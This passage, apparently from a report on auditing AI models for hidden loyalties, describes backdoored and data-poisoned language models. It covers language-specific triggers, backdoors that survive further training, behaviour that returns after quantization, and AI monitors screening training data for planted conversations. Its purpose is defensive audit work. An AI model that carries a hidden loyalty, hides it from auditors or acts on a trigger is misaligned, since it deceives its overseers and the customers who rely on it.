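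Measuring the excess in both the base model and the chat model helps locate its source. An excess in both points to pretraining, while an excess in only the chat model points at least partly to post-training. An excess in only the base model is the easiest to miss, because the released model seems normal even though the loyalty may only be masked. Base models answer direct questions badly, so auditors should have them continue documents instead, which worked best in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests.

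Auditors should repeat these tests in several languages. Post-training may change the model's behavior less in some languages than in others, and the language itself can be the trigger, as in some of Huang and colleagues' backdoors. An audit only in English would miss a loyalty that the model acts on only in Arabic or Japanese.

They should also train copies of the model a little further on varied, politically neutral text and test them again. One clean result is not enough, because the backdoor returned after pirate training. The audit should cover the exact version that customers will use, since the refusals in R1 1776 returned when Perplexity stored the model's parameters at lower precision.

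Records of training data can reveal what behavioural tests miss. In Lamerton and Roger's study, an AI monitor rated samples of 100 training conversations. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations it rated most concerning were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three it rated most concerning was. The monitor did better than the audits of the finished models, because even one correct alarm could start an investigation.

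Pretraining data is much harder to screen. In each of those samples, the monitor wrongly gave two innocent conversations its highest rating, an error rate of about 2%. If 0.01% of the documents in a pretraining corpus were planted, a monitor with the same error rate that caught every planted document would still raise about 200 false alarms for each one. Records are therefore likely to be more useful once the behavioural tests have pointed to a principal. Investigators could then search the corpus for documents about that principal, trace who supplied them, and train a small model without them to see whether the excess disappears.
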